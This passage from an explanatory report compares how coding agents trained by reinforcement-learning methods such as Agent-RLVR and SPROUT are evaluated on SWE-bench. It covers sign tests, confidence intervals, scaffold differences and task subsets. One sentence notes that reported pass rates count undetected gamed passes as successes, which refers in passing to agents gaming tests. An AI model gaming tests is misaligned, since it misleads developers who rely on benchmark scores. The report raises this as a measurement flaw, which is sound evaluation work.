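| A alone solves | B alone solves | Lead | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 13 | 2% |
| 40 | 27 | 13 | 14% |
| 120 | 107 | 13 | 43% |

Two scores can't tell a reader which row applies, which is the problem with Da and colleagues' 13-task lead for hinted data.

A result of 14% doesn't show that the models are equal either. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −0.6 to +5.8 points, so the true lead could be zero or twice the measured one.

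If each model makes several attempts per task, the developer can compare the models' success rates on each task and leave out ties. Treating five attempts at one task as five separate tasks would exaggerate the evidence, because the attempts share the same issue and tests. The sign test also assumes that tasks are independent, which is only roughly true for SWE-bench Verified because its 500 tasks come from 12 projects. The sign test compares two finished models, so it can't replace repeated training runs.

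### How the guided methods measure up

The table applies some of these conditions to four of the main guided methods. The agents had no help during the tests that produced these leads.

| Method | Baseline | Computation | Imitation of the helper | Lead over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-RLVR, Da and colleagues | Same method without hinted attempts | Not equal: the baseline has less training data | No baseline trained only on Claude's attempts | 2.6 points |
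| SPROUT | Plain GRPO on the same tasks | Equal number of attempts, but guided steps take 40% less time | Not needed: the model guides itself | 7.1 to 24.7 points |
| SWE-TRACE, Han and colleagues | RL on test results from the same starting model | The scorer is an extra cost | Both runs start from the same fine-tuned model | 2.4 and 2.7 points |
| SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues | RL on test results | The scorer is an extra cost | Not applicable: the scorer only judges attempts | 1.5 to 3 points |

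By Miller's unpaired formula, only SPROUT's lead on Terminal-Bench is larger than two standard errors, even before allowing for variation between training runs. All the leads also compare ordinary pass rates, which count undetected gamed passes as successes.

Agent-RLVR has the best evidence on the fifth condition because Da and colleagues compared both versions with 32 attempts per task. Liufu and colleagues, whose work is not in the table, controlled best for extra attempts by including a baseline with fresh second attempts.

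### Scores that can't be ranked

Ranking these methods by their final scores can mislead, because even a single model's score depends on how the test is run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the same models performed significantly better on that benchmark after Epoch upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 models scored higher with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold than with one that offers only a command line.

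Developers don't always run the same tasks, either. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, which is more than most of the leads in the table above, though Epoch AI expects the real effect to be much smaller.

Differences between benchmarks are far larger. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reported a best score of 23.3% on its new benchmark, at a time when most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

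Agent-RLVR reached 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and SPROUT reached 40.7% on the DeepSWE benchmark. SPROUT's starting model already scored 37.2% before this training, so its higher score doesn't show that its restarts work better than Agent-RLVR's hints.
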